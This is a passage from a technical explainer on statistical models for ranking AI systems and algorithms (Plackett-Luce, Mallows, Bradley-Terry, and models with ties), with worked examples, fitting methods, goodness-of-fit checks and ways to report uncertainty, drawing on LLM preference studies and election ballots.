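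The Plackett-Luce model gives every system's score the same spread, so it fits erratic systems poorly. Suppose system X comes first on half of the tasks and last on the other half, while Y and Z are evenly matched. The maximum likelihood estimate makes X 0.78 times as strong as each of the others. The fitted model then puts X first 28% of the time, second 32% and last 40%, although X never came second. More tasks would not improve the fit, because a single strength cannot describe a system that is often best and often worst.

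Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, reaches the same limit through survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. The Plackett-Luce likelihood has the same form as the one used to fit the Cox proportional hazards model. In the race, all the clocks may speed up or slow down together, since that does not affect the finishing order. But if A is four times as likely as C to finish in the next instant, that ratio must stay the same for as long as both are running. An erratic system breaks this rule by finishing either very early or very late. Nagpal warns that opinions on polarising subjects can break it too, which would distort the reward models that developers train on human preferences with this formula.

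Gumbel noise is also lopsided, with large positive values more common than equally large negative ones. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a strong system is therefore less likely to come last than a weak one is to come first. In the example, the strongest system comes last with probability 10.5%, and the weakest comes first with probability 14.3%. The Mallows model gives 14.3% for both.

For the same reason, the probabilities of the rankings would change if a judge picked the worst system first, then the next worst, with probabilities proportional to 1/w. Every pair would keep the same odds, but the probability of A C B would rise from 0.190 to 0.229, and that of B A C would fall from 0.229 to 0.190.

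Unlike the Plackett-Luce model, the Mallows model does not give each item a score. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) notes that it is not a random utility model, meaning one that adds noise to a value for each item and then sorts the items by the results. The Mallows model puts the noise in the comparisons between items, so it does not measure how far apart two systems are in quality.

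### Pairs, short lists and subsets

With two systems, the formula reduces to $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$, the Bradley-Terry probability that A ranks above B. An evaluator can therefore estimate a single set of strengths from both pairwise votes and rankings of many systems.

Collecting whole rankings can take much less computation than comparing items in pairs. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 12 optimisation algorithms. Comparing every pair eight times, with two fresh runs for each comparison, takes 1,056 runs. Running all 12 algorithms on the same eight problems provides as many comparisons with 96 runs. However, the analyst has to assume that the model is right about how whole rankings form, as well as about pairs.

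Many rankings are incomplete, and the probability the model assigns to one depends on why it is incomplete. Suppose we add a system D with strength 1, and a record reads "A, then B". If the judge saw all four systems and named the best two, the probability is 4/8 × 2/4, or 0.25. If the judge saw only A and B, it is 4/6, or 0.67. The strengths of C and D count in the denominators only in the first case, because there the judge placed A and B above them.

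*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) found that software for the model tended to support only one of these cases. An evaluator needs to know why a system is missing from a list, because a system left off a leaderboard's printed top ten ranked below all ten, while a system that nobody ran on the task was never compared with them.

A ranking of a subset of systems needs no further correction. According to *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026), it makes no difference whether the judge ranked only those systems or ranked a longer list from which someone later deleted the rest. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, provided nobody chose which systems to delete by looking at the results.

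### Finding the strengths

A ranking of m systems contains m − 1 choices, because the last place is forced. If the rankings are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum over all the choices in all of them. Writing β for the log-strengths, it is

$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_{\text{choices}}\Big[\beta_{\text{chosen}} - \ln\!\!\sum_{j\ \text{available}}\!\! e^{\beta_j}\Big].$$

The first term is linear in β. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials never curves downward, so subtracting it leaves a function that never curves upward and therefore has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. Hunter shows that the maximum is also unique if the scale of the strengths is fixed and comparisons connect all the systems.

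A finite maximum does not always exist. The condition on wins between groups is the same as for paired comparisons, with each system counted as beating every system ranked below it. Hunter had this problem with data from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock car series, which had 36 races and 87 drivers. Hunter had to remove four drivers who came last in every race they entered, because their estimated strengths would have fallen to zero. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by adding an imaginary competitor, against which every item gets half a win and half a loss. This also pulls the strengths toward equality, though only slightly when there are many rankings.

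#### One iteration of Hunter's algorithm

No formula gives the strengths directly, and they are hard to solve for because each logarithm contains several of them. Hunter replaces each of these logarithms with a straight line that touches it at the current strengths. The resulting function, the minorisation, never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current strengths. It has a separate term for each system, so it is easy to maximise. Any step from the current strengths that raises this function raises the log-likelihood at least as much.

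The resulting update has a simple interpretation. For each system, count how often it was chosen, which is the number of rankings in which it did not come last. Then work out how often the current strengths would lead one to expect it to be chosen, given which systems were available each time. The new strength is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{times chosen}}{\text{times expected}}.$$

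The five task rankings from the invented benchmark were A B C D, B A C D, A C B D, A B D C and C A D B. All strengths start at 1, so a system that is still available has a 1/4 chance of being chosen first, 1/3 second and 1/2 third. A's expected number of choices is 1/4 for each of the three rankings where it came first and 1/4 + 1/3 for each of the two where it came second, which totals 1.92. A was actually chosen five times, so its strength rises to 5/1.92, or 2.61.

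| System | Places | Times chosen | Times expected | New strength | Rescaled to sum to 1 | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 1.92 | 2.61 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| B | 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 | 4 | 3.58 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| C | 3, 3, 2, 4, 1 | 4 | 4.08 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 2 | 5.42 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The next iteration repeats the calculation from the new strengths. A's rescaled strength goes to 0.60, then 0.64, and settles at 0.68.

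The strengths put the systems in the same order as the Kemeny ranking and show which adjacent systems are close. The fitted model puts A above B with probability 81%, B above C with 57% and C above D with 73%. The Mallows model gave 73% for all three pairs. The two models differ more in the earlier example of 100 tasks, where A beat B on 95 and B beat C on 55. If B leads C on three of the five tasks that A lost, the Plackett-Luce estimates are 94% and 54%, while the Mallows model gave 78% for both.

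Maximum likelihood estimation makes no allowance for small samples. In Hunter's NASCAR estimates, a driver who finished fourth in his only race was rated about eight times as strong as Mark Martin, who had the best average place among those who drove all 36 races. A new AI system with one good result could top a leaderboard in the same way. Bayesian methods can reduce this effect with a prior. *Bayesian Inference for Plackett-Luce Ranking Models* (Guiver and Snelson, 2009) tests one such method on the same races.

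#### A faster method

On the NASCAR data, Hunter's algorithm converged in 26 iterations and needed about one sixty-fifth of the arithmetic of a modified Newton-Raphson method, a standard alternative. But it can be very slow when most pairs of systems have never been compared. In *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, Maystre and Grossglauser ran it on 1.1 million comparisons between about 16,000 YouTube videos, which took 8,680 iterations and more than six hours. They suspect it was slow because each update to a video's strength uses only the strengths of the videos it has been compared with, so information spreads slowly through a sparse network.

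Their own method finished the same job in 12 iterations and seven minutes. It uses an imaginary marker that jumps from a system that lost a choice to the system that won it. If A won 60 of 90 votes against B, the marker jumps from B to A at rate 60 and from A to B at rate 30. In the long run it spends two-thirds of its time at A, which matches the estimated strengths of 2 to 1.

With larger sets, each choice increases the jump rates by 1 divided by the total strength of the available systems. Those strengths are unknown, so the method starts by treating them as equal, finds the share of time the marker spends on each system, uses those shares as the new strengths, and repeats. The process converges to the maximum likelihood estimate, and a single round already gives a good approximation.

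Rank breaking is a shortcut that splits each ranking into all its pairs and treats them as separate votes, although pairs from one ranking are not independent. In simulations with 1,024 items, Maystre and Grossglauser found that rank breaking made the estimates markedly less accurate, and that the loss of accuracy grew with the length of the rankings. Wurth and colleagues add that counting these pairs as separate evidence makes the results look more certain than they are.

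### Ties

The basic model does not allow ties, which are common in evaluation. Two systems may both answer 71 of 100 questions correctly, or a voter may call two answers equally good.

One approach treats a tie as an unknown order. Wurth and colleagues average the log-likelihood over all possible orders of the tied systems, so a tie between two systems counts as half a win for each. This suits equal scores on a short test, where more questions would probably have separated the systems.

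The other approach makes a tie an outcome in its own right, which suits a voter who sees no difference. Roger Davidson proposed a rule for pairs in 1970. The probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions

$$w_A : w_B : \delta\sqrt{w_A w_B},$$

where δ sets how common ties are. Evenly matched systems tie with probability δ/(2 + δ). With strengths 4 and 2 and δ = 0.5, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 27%, and 19% of comparisons are ties. Leaving the ties aside, the odds are still 2 to 1. If every pair meets equally often, the estimated strengths give the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

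Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extended the rule to larger sets. The probability of a tie among t systems is proportional to a parameter $\delta_t$ times the geometric mean of their strengths. The model builds a full ranking by making such a choice at each stage and removing all the systems that tied.

Firth and colleagues describe this as compatible with Luce's axiom, because the probabilities of outright wins remain proportional to strength. Wurth and colleagues object that a third system can still affect a pair, and a calculation confirms this for full rankings. If C is added to the example with strength 1, and $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ are set to 0.5, the probability that A ranks above B falls from 54% to 50%. The odds of A ranking above B, excluding ties between them, fall from 2:1 to 1.86:1. This happens because C can tie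 with A or B at the top and leave the other behind. Modeling ties this way therefore removes the guarantee that systems can be dropped without affecting the rest.

The Davidson-Luce model also requires much more computation as the number of systems grows, since 20 systems can produce more than a million sets of winners at the first stage alone. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) notes that allowing ties among more than four items may be computationally prohibitive, and proposes a version of the race in which finishing times are whole numbers. Systems with the same finishing time are tied.

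## Which model fits a set of rankings better, and how can one tell?

Both models can be written as a series of choices from the top, which shows where they differ. In the Mallows version, as described in *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023), each remaining system has a weight of φ raised to the number of remaining systems above it in the reference ordering. With three systems and φ = 0.5, the weights for first place are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, in the same proportions as Plackett-Luce strengths of 4, 2 and 1. That is why the two A, B, C examples agreed on four of the six rankings. They differed on the two that start with B because the Mallows weights of A and C change once B is chosen, while their Plackett-Luce strengths stay the same.

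A difference this small takes a lot of data to detect. If rankings came from Plackett-Luce with strengths 4, 2 and 1, an evaluator would need about 240 for the expected evidence against the Mallows model with φ = 0.5 to reach odds of 20 to 1.

The gap is much wider when there is a clear leader. With strengths of 10, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, Plackett-Luce puts A above B with probability 91% and B above C with probability 50%. No Mallows model can reproduce this, because B and C are equal only when φ = 1, and then A has no lead either. The closest Mallows model, with φ at about 0.36, gives 73% for both pairs. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) likewise criticizes Condorcet's model for ignoring how strong a preference is.

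Plackett-Luce cannot reproduce the Mallows model either. At φ = 0.5, the Mallows odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, but 3.2 to 1 for A over C, where Plackett-Luce would give 4 to 1 from the same first two odds. So neither model is a special case of the other, although Plackett-Luce has more adjustable parameters. With ten systems it has nine free strengths, while the Mallows model has an ordering and a single number for the spread. *Ranking Distributions based on Noisy Sorting* (El Mesaoudi-Paul, Hüllermeier and Busa-Fekete, 2018) likens the Mallows model to a normal distribution, which also has only a location and a spread.

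### When the fitted orderings conflict

The two models usually put the systems in the same order, but they can differ. Suppose three systems take 100 tasks. On 51 the order is A, B, C, and on the other 49 it is B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C every time. The Kemeny ranking, and so the Mallows reference ordering, is A, B, C, with a total distance of 98 from the observed rankings, compared with 100 for the next best, B, A, C. Plackett-Luce instead puts B first, with strengths of about 0.60 for B, 0.23 for A and 0.17 for C.

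This happens because B beat C 100 times out of 100, and Plackett-Luce has to give B far more strength than C to make that record likely. A's record against C is nearly even, so A's strength has to be close to C's and therefore well below B's. As a result, the model predicts A against B badly, but that pair is almost even, so putting the wrong system ahead hurts the fit less there than it would elsewhere.

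The Mallows ordering here satisfies pairwise majority consistency, which means that if the majorities on all the pairs form a ranking, the fitted ordering must be that ranking. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) proves that maximum likelihood estimation lacks this property for a large class of models fitted to paired comparisons, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model with normal noise. Bradley-Terry lacks it in the example too. If we split the 100 rankings into 300 pairs and fit the model, B comes first again, with a strength of 0.58 against 0.29 for A.

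Noothigattu and colleagues see this as a trade-off rather than a pathology, since the estimate respects a strong preference on one pair even if that overrides a majority on another. The same models do satisfy a basic requirement called monotonicity, under which an extra win for A over B can never lower A relative to any other system. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), however, count the failure of such axioms as a reason to look for other methods in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which studies the reward models that developers fit to people's choices between answers.

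Which ordering is more useful depends on the decision. Someone choosing between A and B for one more task of the same kind has a very slight reason to pick A, but B is the better choice for avoiding the worst system, because A comes last on 49 tasks and B on none.

### The better model can still be a bad one

Likelihood measures fit to the whole set of rankings with a single number. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that each description assigns to the 100 observed rankings.

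| Description | Log-likelihood | Typical probability of an observed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All six rankings equally likely | −179 | 17% |
| Mallows, φ = 0.55 | −164 | 19% |
| Plackett-Luce | −155 | 21% |
| Two groups of tasks, each with its own ordering | −69 | 50% |

Plackett-Luce fits the data clearly better than the Mallows model. The unrounded log-likelihoods differ by about 9.4, which makes the data roughly 12,000 times as probable under Plackett-Luce. But both models fit barely better than chance, and a description with two groups of tasks fits far better than either. The ranking that Plackett-Luce makes most probable, B A C at 35%, never occurred in the data.

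The data can also appear to strongly support the ordering from a model that fits poorly. If we force A and B to have equal strengths, the Plackett-Luce log-likelihood falls from −155 to −166. An analyst who trusted the model would conclude beyond reasonable doubt that B is stronger than A, although A beat B on most of the tasks.

The two-group description gives probability zero to the other four rankings, so a single new task with C in first place would refute it. A usable version would need some noise within each group.

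### Observed and predicted rates

A single likelihood doesn't show where a model goes wrong. For that, the simplest check is to work out how often the fitted model expects each system to beat each other one, and compare this with the data. The same can be done for first places. In the 51/49 example, the results are:

| | Observed | Mallows | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 51% | 64% | 28% |
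| A above C | 51% | 73% | 57% |
| B above C | 100% | 64% | 78% |
| A first | 51% | 54% | 23% |
| B first | 49% | 30% | 60% |
| C first | 0% | 16% | 17% |

Plackett-Luce has the higher likelihood, so it fits the rankings better overall, but the Mallows model is much closer on how often A comes first. Mallows is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who wants to know that frequency.

Published results sometimes allow the same check. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* compared five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One, called Base, had no fine-tuning. The other four learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers, and differed in whose preferences counted:

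- Full PRISM used the preferences of 1,394 people from a dataset called PRISM.
- Soft Panel used the same people but weighted each by the chance of being picked for a panel that matches the US population.
- Hard Panel used one such panel of 145.
- US-Rep used 230 people whom the dataset marks as representative of the United States.

GPT-5.2, acting as judge, ranked the five answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, which gave 15,000 rankings. Mallows, Plackett-Luce, Kemeny, Bradley-Terry and two scoring rules based on pairwise wins all produced the same order from these rankings: Hard Panel, US-Rep, Soft Panel, Full PRISM, Base.

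The paper reports a Mallows dispersion of "φ = 0.219". Under the convention used here, neighbours in the central ranking would then come out in the right order 82% of the time. Yet Hard Panel beat US-Rep in only 57.6% of comparisons, and Soft Panel beat Full PRISM in only 52.0%. The figure makes sense as the exponent θ, which would give φ = 0.80 and put neighbours in the right order 55% of the time.

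From the published parameters one can calculate the share of its comparisons that each system should win:

| System | Observed | Mallows | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 61.5% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| US-Rep | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.4% |
| Soft Panel | 50.1% | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| Full PRISM | 48.2% | 44.6% | 50.7% |
| Base | 37.2% | 39.3% | 32.6% |

The Mallows model spaces the systems evenly, so it predicts a gap between US-Rep and Full PRISM more than twice the real one. Plackett-Luce fits the top two systems well but underrates Base. The paper's Bradley-Terry scores come within half a point of every observed share, so a single strength per system is enough to describe the pairwise results. Plackett-Luce misses on Base because it also has to fit the full rankings. It would underrate Base if Base came last very often but also did well on a fair number of questions, because it can't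 describe an erratic system.

To test whether the ordering was stable, the researchers used the bootstrap: they drew 1,000 new samples of rankings from their data, with replacement, and refitted the Mallows model to each. The ordering was the same every time. For a smaller set of AI models with 1 billion parameters, it was the same 94% of the time. This agreement shows that another sample of the same size would probably give the same ordering, but it doesn't show that the Mallows model describes the rankings well.

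Even the stability is somewhat overstated, because the researchers resampled the 15,000 rankings as if they were independent. The rankings came from 3,000 questions, and the five rankings for each question were very similar, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.776 (identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). The fitted Mallows model implies a correlation of only about 0.18 between a typical ranking and the reference ordering, so most of the scatter came from differences between questions.

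Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of fit. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 language models on four mathematics benchmarks, with 80 runs per question. Depending on the benchmark, between 19 and 34 of the methods gave exactly the same ordering as average accuracy, while the methods that differed most from it had correlations with it of 0.68 to 0.79. Many of the methods use the same information. When each answer is either right or wrong, for example, the Plackett-Luce likelihood depends only on how often each system succeeded where another failed. With that much data, the choice of method often makes no difference to the ordering, whether or not the underlying model is realistic.

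### Noise at the top and at the bottom

People who rank things often think hard about the first few places and fill in the rest carelessly. The Mallows model can't represent this, because it makes the top system in the reference ordering come first exactly as often as the bottom one comes last. Plackett-Luce allows the lower places to be noisier if the weakest systems have similar strengths. But it also assumes that, while two systems are both still unranked, the odds of choosing one over the other are the same for ninth place as for first.

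Pearce, Lipman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?* that voters in elections know the leading candidates and may order the obscure ones almost at random. They use an extension of Plackett-Luce that William Benter proposed in 1994 for horse races. It raises all the strengths to a power α, which is 1 for first place and can be lower for each later place. If one system is four times as strong as another, the odds between them are 4 to 1 when α is 1, 2 to 1 when α is 0.5, and even when α is 0.

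One way to test the assumption of equal odds is to estimate the strengths twice, once from first choices alone and once from whole rankings. If Plackett-Luce is right, the two sets of estimates should differ only by sampling error. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) provides both. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four chatbots side by side and then ranked them, once for each of four subject areas. One chatbot was an ordinary Llama model. Two were versions fine-tuned on human preferences, one with the preferences pooled and the other with an adjustment for each user. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt. The table gives the odds of choosing each one relative to the ordinary model, with 95% confidence intervals.

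| Chatbot | First choices only | Whole rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, adjusted for each user | 1.70 (1.51–1.92) | 1.40 (1.30–1.51) |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 1.60 (1.42–1.82) | 1.30 (1.20–1.41) |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 0.80 (0.70–0.93) | 0.77 (0.71–0.83) |

The estimates for whole rankings come from a rank-ordered logit, which uses the Plackett-Luce formula with extra terms for technical faults during the conversations. Kirk and colleagues also fitted a plain Plackett-Luce model to the trials without faults. The fitted strengths were 0.31, 0.30 and 0.17 for the three chatbots in the table and 0.22 for the ordinary model. These strengths give nearly the same odds as the logit.

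They call the conclusions from the different analyses "substantively identical". That is fair for the order of the chatbots, but the estimated gaps between them differ. Odds of 1.70 mean that the user-adjusted chatbot would beat the ordinary one in 63% of pairs, while the Plackett-Luce estimate is 59%. Both fine-tuned chatbots were ranked first more often than their overall rankings would suggest.

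Perhaps some people liked the fine-tuned chatbots very much and others disliked them, which would give those chatbots many first places and a fair number of low ones. Careless ranking lower down is another possible explanation, but it should also have moved the prompted chatbot's figure of 0.80 towards 1, and that figure fell to 0.77.

An evaluator who uses only first choices avoids the problem but discards information. The standard error of the difference between the two fine-tuned chatbots was 0.057 on the log-odds scale with first choices and 0.041 with whole rankings. Neither analysis found a significant difference. If the lower places follow different rules from the top one, some of the extra precision is not real, so it makes sense to report both analyses.

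PRISM-X also shows that very different individual rankings can produce nearly the same strengths, because strengths describe a whole population. In the study, GPT-4o played each participant, read that person's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. The Plackett-Luce strengths from these simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the real ones. Yet the simulation picked the person's actual favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and it put the two fine-tuned chatbots in the opposite order.

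### Rankings the model has not seen

A model with more parameters can fit a set of rankings better simply because it can match more of their chance variation. The usual remedy is to fit each model to some of the rankings and compare the probabilities the models assign to the rest.

El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues compared ranking models on 213 real datasets from elections, film rankings and sports, with 3 to 10 items each. They fitted each model to half the rankings and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. The split mattered when they compared a model with one noise parameter to an extension of it with a separate probability for every pair. When they fitted and tested on the same data, the extension was better on 212 datasets and tied on the other. When they tested on unseen rankings, it was better on 188 and worse on 25. The extra parameters therefore usually captured real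 patterns, but testing on the same data could not have identified the 25 datasets where they made the results worse.

In the same experiment, the Mallows model predicted unseen rankings better than an earlier model, based on sorting with occasional mistakes, on 156 of the 213 datasets. It predicted worse than a new one-parameter model of the same kind on 167. The experiment did not include Plackett-Luce, so it doesn't show which of the two standard models usually predicts better.

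If a judge ranked the answers to each question five times, all five rankings should go into the same half of the data, because otherwise the model is tested on near-copies of the data it was fitted to. The models must also predict the same kind of result. A full ranking of ten systems has a far lower probability than one paired comparison, so their log-likelihoods are not comparable. Plackett-Luce also needs a prior or a similar safeguard. Without one, a system that always comes last in the first half gets a strength of zero, and the model then assigns zero probability to any better result for that system in the second half.

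The sortition study reports a log-likelihood of −14,107 on held-out rankings for the Mallows model, roughly what the fitted model should achieve on 3,000 rankings. Pure chance would give about −14,362, so the model improves the log-likelihood by less than 0.1 per ranking. The study reports no matching figure for Plackett-Luce, so the result can't show which model predicts better.

Even this method distinguishes the models poorly when there are few tasks. On the five tasks of the invented benchmark, the maximum log-likelihood is −11.7 for Plackett-Luce and −11.8 for the Mallows model, so the choice between them has to rest on which model's assumptions seem more plausible.

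When there is too little data to hold any back, one can instead penalise each model for its parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 times the log-likelihood plus ln n for each parameter, where n is the number of rankings, and lower values are better. In the 51/49 example, it is 318 for Plackett-Luce with two free strengths and 333 for the Mallows model with one dispersion parameter. The Mallows reference ordering is also estimated from the data, and how to count it is debatable, but counting it would only raise that model's BIC. BIC, like the likelihood, only compares models with each other, so the model with the lower value may still fit the rankings poorly.

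### Formal tests

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the gaps between observed and predicted counts are larger than chance would produce. Pearson's chi-squared test squares the gap for each possible ranking, divides it by the predicted count and adds up the results. For the 51/49 example, the total is about 140 for Plackett-Luce and 202 for the Mallows model. If the models were correct, these totals would exceed 7.8 and 9.5 respectively only 5% of the time, so the test rejects both.

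With more systems, most of the possible rankings never occur, and the test becomes unreliable. Pearce and colleagues consider it impractical for five or more systems. In 1983, Ayala Cohen and Colin Mallows suggested comparing summaries of the rankings instead. *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model* (2020) follows this approach. It starts with the share of rankings that put each item in each position, shows the errors as a heat map, and notes that one can go on to pairs, then triples. This order makes sense because pairs are worth checking only if the model gets the positions right, when it may still be wrong about which systems do well together.

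*Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) turns such summaries into a formal test, called a posterior predictive check. The analyst draws parameter values that are plausible given the data, simulates a dataset of the same size from them, and measures how far the simulated and real data each lie from the model's predictions. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the simulated data lie at least as far from the predictions as the real data. The paper runs one check on how often each item ranks first and another on how often each item beats each other item, and treats a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of poor fit.

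P-values are of little use in very large datasets. With 15,000 independent rankings, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 0.4 percentage points, so a test would reject a model for an error of one point, which hardly matters in practice. Pearce and colleagues had more than a million ballots from New York's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, in which voters could rank up to five of eleven candidates. They dropped formal tests and looked at how large the errors were in three summaries: first places, second places among voters who put the winner first, and the order of every pair of candidates.

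The check on second places was chosen to test an assumption in one of the models, which treats all ballots of the same length with the winner, Zohran Mamdani, in first place as equally probable. This model has a single reference ordering, whose maximum likelihood estimate matches the order that comes from eliminating the weakest candidate round by round. The assumption was doubtful because Mamdani and another candidate, Brad Lander, had each asked their supporters to rank the other second. Among Mamdani's voters, Lander received about 266,000 more second places than the model predicted. Anyone checking a ranking of AI systems can likewise find the assumption most likely to be false and pick a summary of the data that would reveal the error.

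A Benter model with three groups of voters and only 44 parameters did far better. Its largest error in first places was 3.8%, for Mamdani, and its predictions for second places and pairs were almost exact. But each group has its own strengths for the candidates, and no obvious rule combines them into one ordering.

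## How is uncertainty about the ordering calculated and reported?

Suppose system A beats system B on 12 of 20 tasks. The chance that A wins the next task is about 0.59. The probability that A is the better system, meaning that it would win more than half of all such tasks, is about 0.81. Reports often confuse these two numbers. The 0.59 mostly reflects how much results vary from task to task, while the 0.81 reflects the uncertainty about A's true win rate after only 20 tasks.

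Suppose system A beats another system on 12 of 20 tasks. Let p be the share of all such tasks that A would win. A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the results are seen. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the results, $p^{12}(1-p)^8$, and rescales the product to have an area of 1. This gives the posterior distribution of p, which shows how plausible each value is after the 20 tasks. Its mean, 13/22, is the probability that A wins the next task, and its area above one half is the probability that A is better.

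| A's record | Chance of winning the next task | Probability of winning more than half of such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 120 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.998 |

Testing on more tasks makes it more certain which of two systems is better, but it doesn't make the better system win more often. Likewise, a Mallows dispersion of 0.8 means that whole rankings differ a great deal from task to task, yet with thousands of tasks the reference ordering can still be almost certain.

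The calculations below treat tasks as independent draws from one population. If the tasks fall into groups that favour different systems, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Resampling the tasks

The bootstrap needs no prior. The sortition study resampled individual rankings, but drawing whole tasks with replacement is safer because results from the same task are related. The analyst repeats the analysis on each new set of tasks and counts how often each outcome occurs.

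The invented benchmark of four systems and five tasks is small enough to check every possible resample. Drawing five tasks with replacement gives 3,125 equally likely outcomes. The Kemeny ranking puts A first in 88% of them, A above B in 94%, B above C in 68% and C above D in 94%. The complete ordering A B C D occurs in only 57%.

These percentages measure how stable the result is, not how likely it is to be true. With few tasks, they can be far too high as estimates of that likelihood. All five tasks put A above D, so every resample does too, and the bootstrap reports 100%. Under the uniform prior, five wins out of five give a 98% probability that A is better than D.

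Near-ties cause a different problem, which adding more tasks does not fix. Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, explain that the usual theory behind the bootstrap does not cover ranks, which jump from one whole number to the next. If two systems are exactly equal, chance will still put one ahead in the data, and the resamples will scatter around that accidental lead. In roughly one experiment in ten, one of the two equal systems will be ahead in at least 95% of resamples. One remedy they cite, from Hall and Miller, is to draw resamples smaller than the original data.

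### Large-sample intervals for strengths

For the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models, a shortcut avoids resampling. With enough data, the estimated log-strengths are roughly normally distributed around their true values, and their spread can be calculated from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the peak is sharp, even a small change in the strengths would fit the data much worse, so the estimates are precise.

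If A wins 12 comparisons and loses 8, the estimated difference in log-strength is ln(12/8), or 0.41, and its standard error is √(1/12 + 1/8), or 0.46. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −0.49 to 1.30. This corresponds to a win rate for A of 38% to 79%.

For full rankings, each choice adds to a matrix of information about the log-strengths:

$$I = \sum_{\text{choices}} \left[\operatorname{diag}(q) - q\,q^{\top}\right],$$

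where q lists the fitted probabilities of picking each available system. A choice reveals most about two systems when both had a good chance of being picked. Fixing one system's log-strength at zero and inverting the rest of the matrix gives the variances and covariances of the others. On the five invented tasks, A's estimated strength is 4.4 times B's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.7 to 28. Five tasks are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable, so even this wide interval is only a rough guide.

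Analysts often draw a separate interval for each system and check whether the intervals overlap. This is too strict a test of whether two systems differ. If the two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but the 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. A better test is to calculate an interval for the difference, using the covariance of the two estimates.

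### Posterior distributions for Plackett-Luce

The Bayesian method from the opening example extends to any number of systems. Calvo, Ceberio and Lozano (2018) introduced it in *Bayesian Inference for Algorithm Ranking Analysis* to compare optimisation algorithms, because earlier Bayesian comparisons handled only two algorithms at a time. They turned each set of results into a ranking and used the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Their prior was a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. With two systems and both parameters set to 1, it is the uniform prior.

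The posterior has no convenient formula, so a computer draws many sets of strengths from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. One efficient version uses the random finishing times from the race described earlier. Pearce and Erosheva (2025), in *Bayesian Rank-Clustering*, explain its two steps:

1. Given the current strengths, draw an imaginary waiting time for each choice. It follows an exponential distribution whose rate is the total strength of the systems still available.
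2. Given those times, draw each system's new strength from a gamma distribution. Its average is roughly the number of times the system was chosen divided by the total time for which it was available.

The analyst discards the repetitions from an initial period. Each later repetition gives one draw, a plausible set of strengths, which the analyst sorts to get a plausible ordering. The share of draws in which A has the greatest strength is the probability that A is the best system. The same method gives the probability that A is among the k strongest systems, or that A is stronger than B.

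Calvo and colleagues use "probability of being the best" to mean a system's chance of coming first on one new run, which equals its strength when all strengths are rescaled to sum to 1. In the 12-of-20 example, this figure is 0.59 for A, whereas the probability that A is the better system is 0.81. A reader who confused the two would think the evidence much weaker than it is. The gap can be far larger with many systems. For example, a system that is certainly the strongest of eleven may come first on only 15% of runs.

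#### Eleven algorithms on 23 problems

Calvo, Shir and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Performance Analysis for Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking*, applied the method to 11 algorithms on 23 problems. Each problem came in four sizes, and each algorithm ran 11 times on each size, for 11,132 runs in total. For a given problem and target, they ranked the algorithms in each run by how quickly they reached the target. They reported 90% credible intervals, which contain the true value with probability 0.9 according to the posterior.

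On one problem, where a solution is a string of 625 bits, randomised local search had an estimated 0.426 chance of being the fastest algorithm, with an interval from 0.272 to 0.585. A greedy hill climber had an estimated chance of 0.03. The interval for randomised local search is wide because there were only 11 rankings, and more runs would narrow it. They would not push the estimate towards 1, because other algorithms are faster in many runs.

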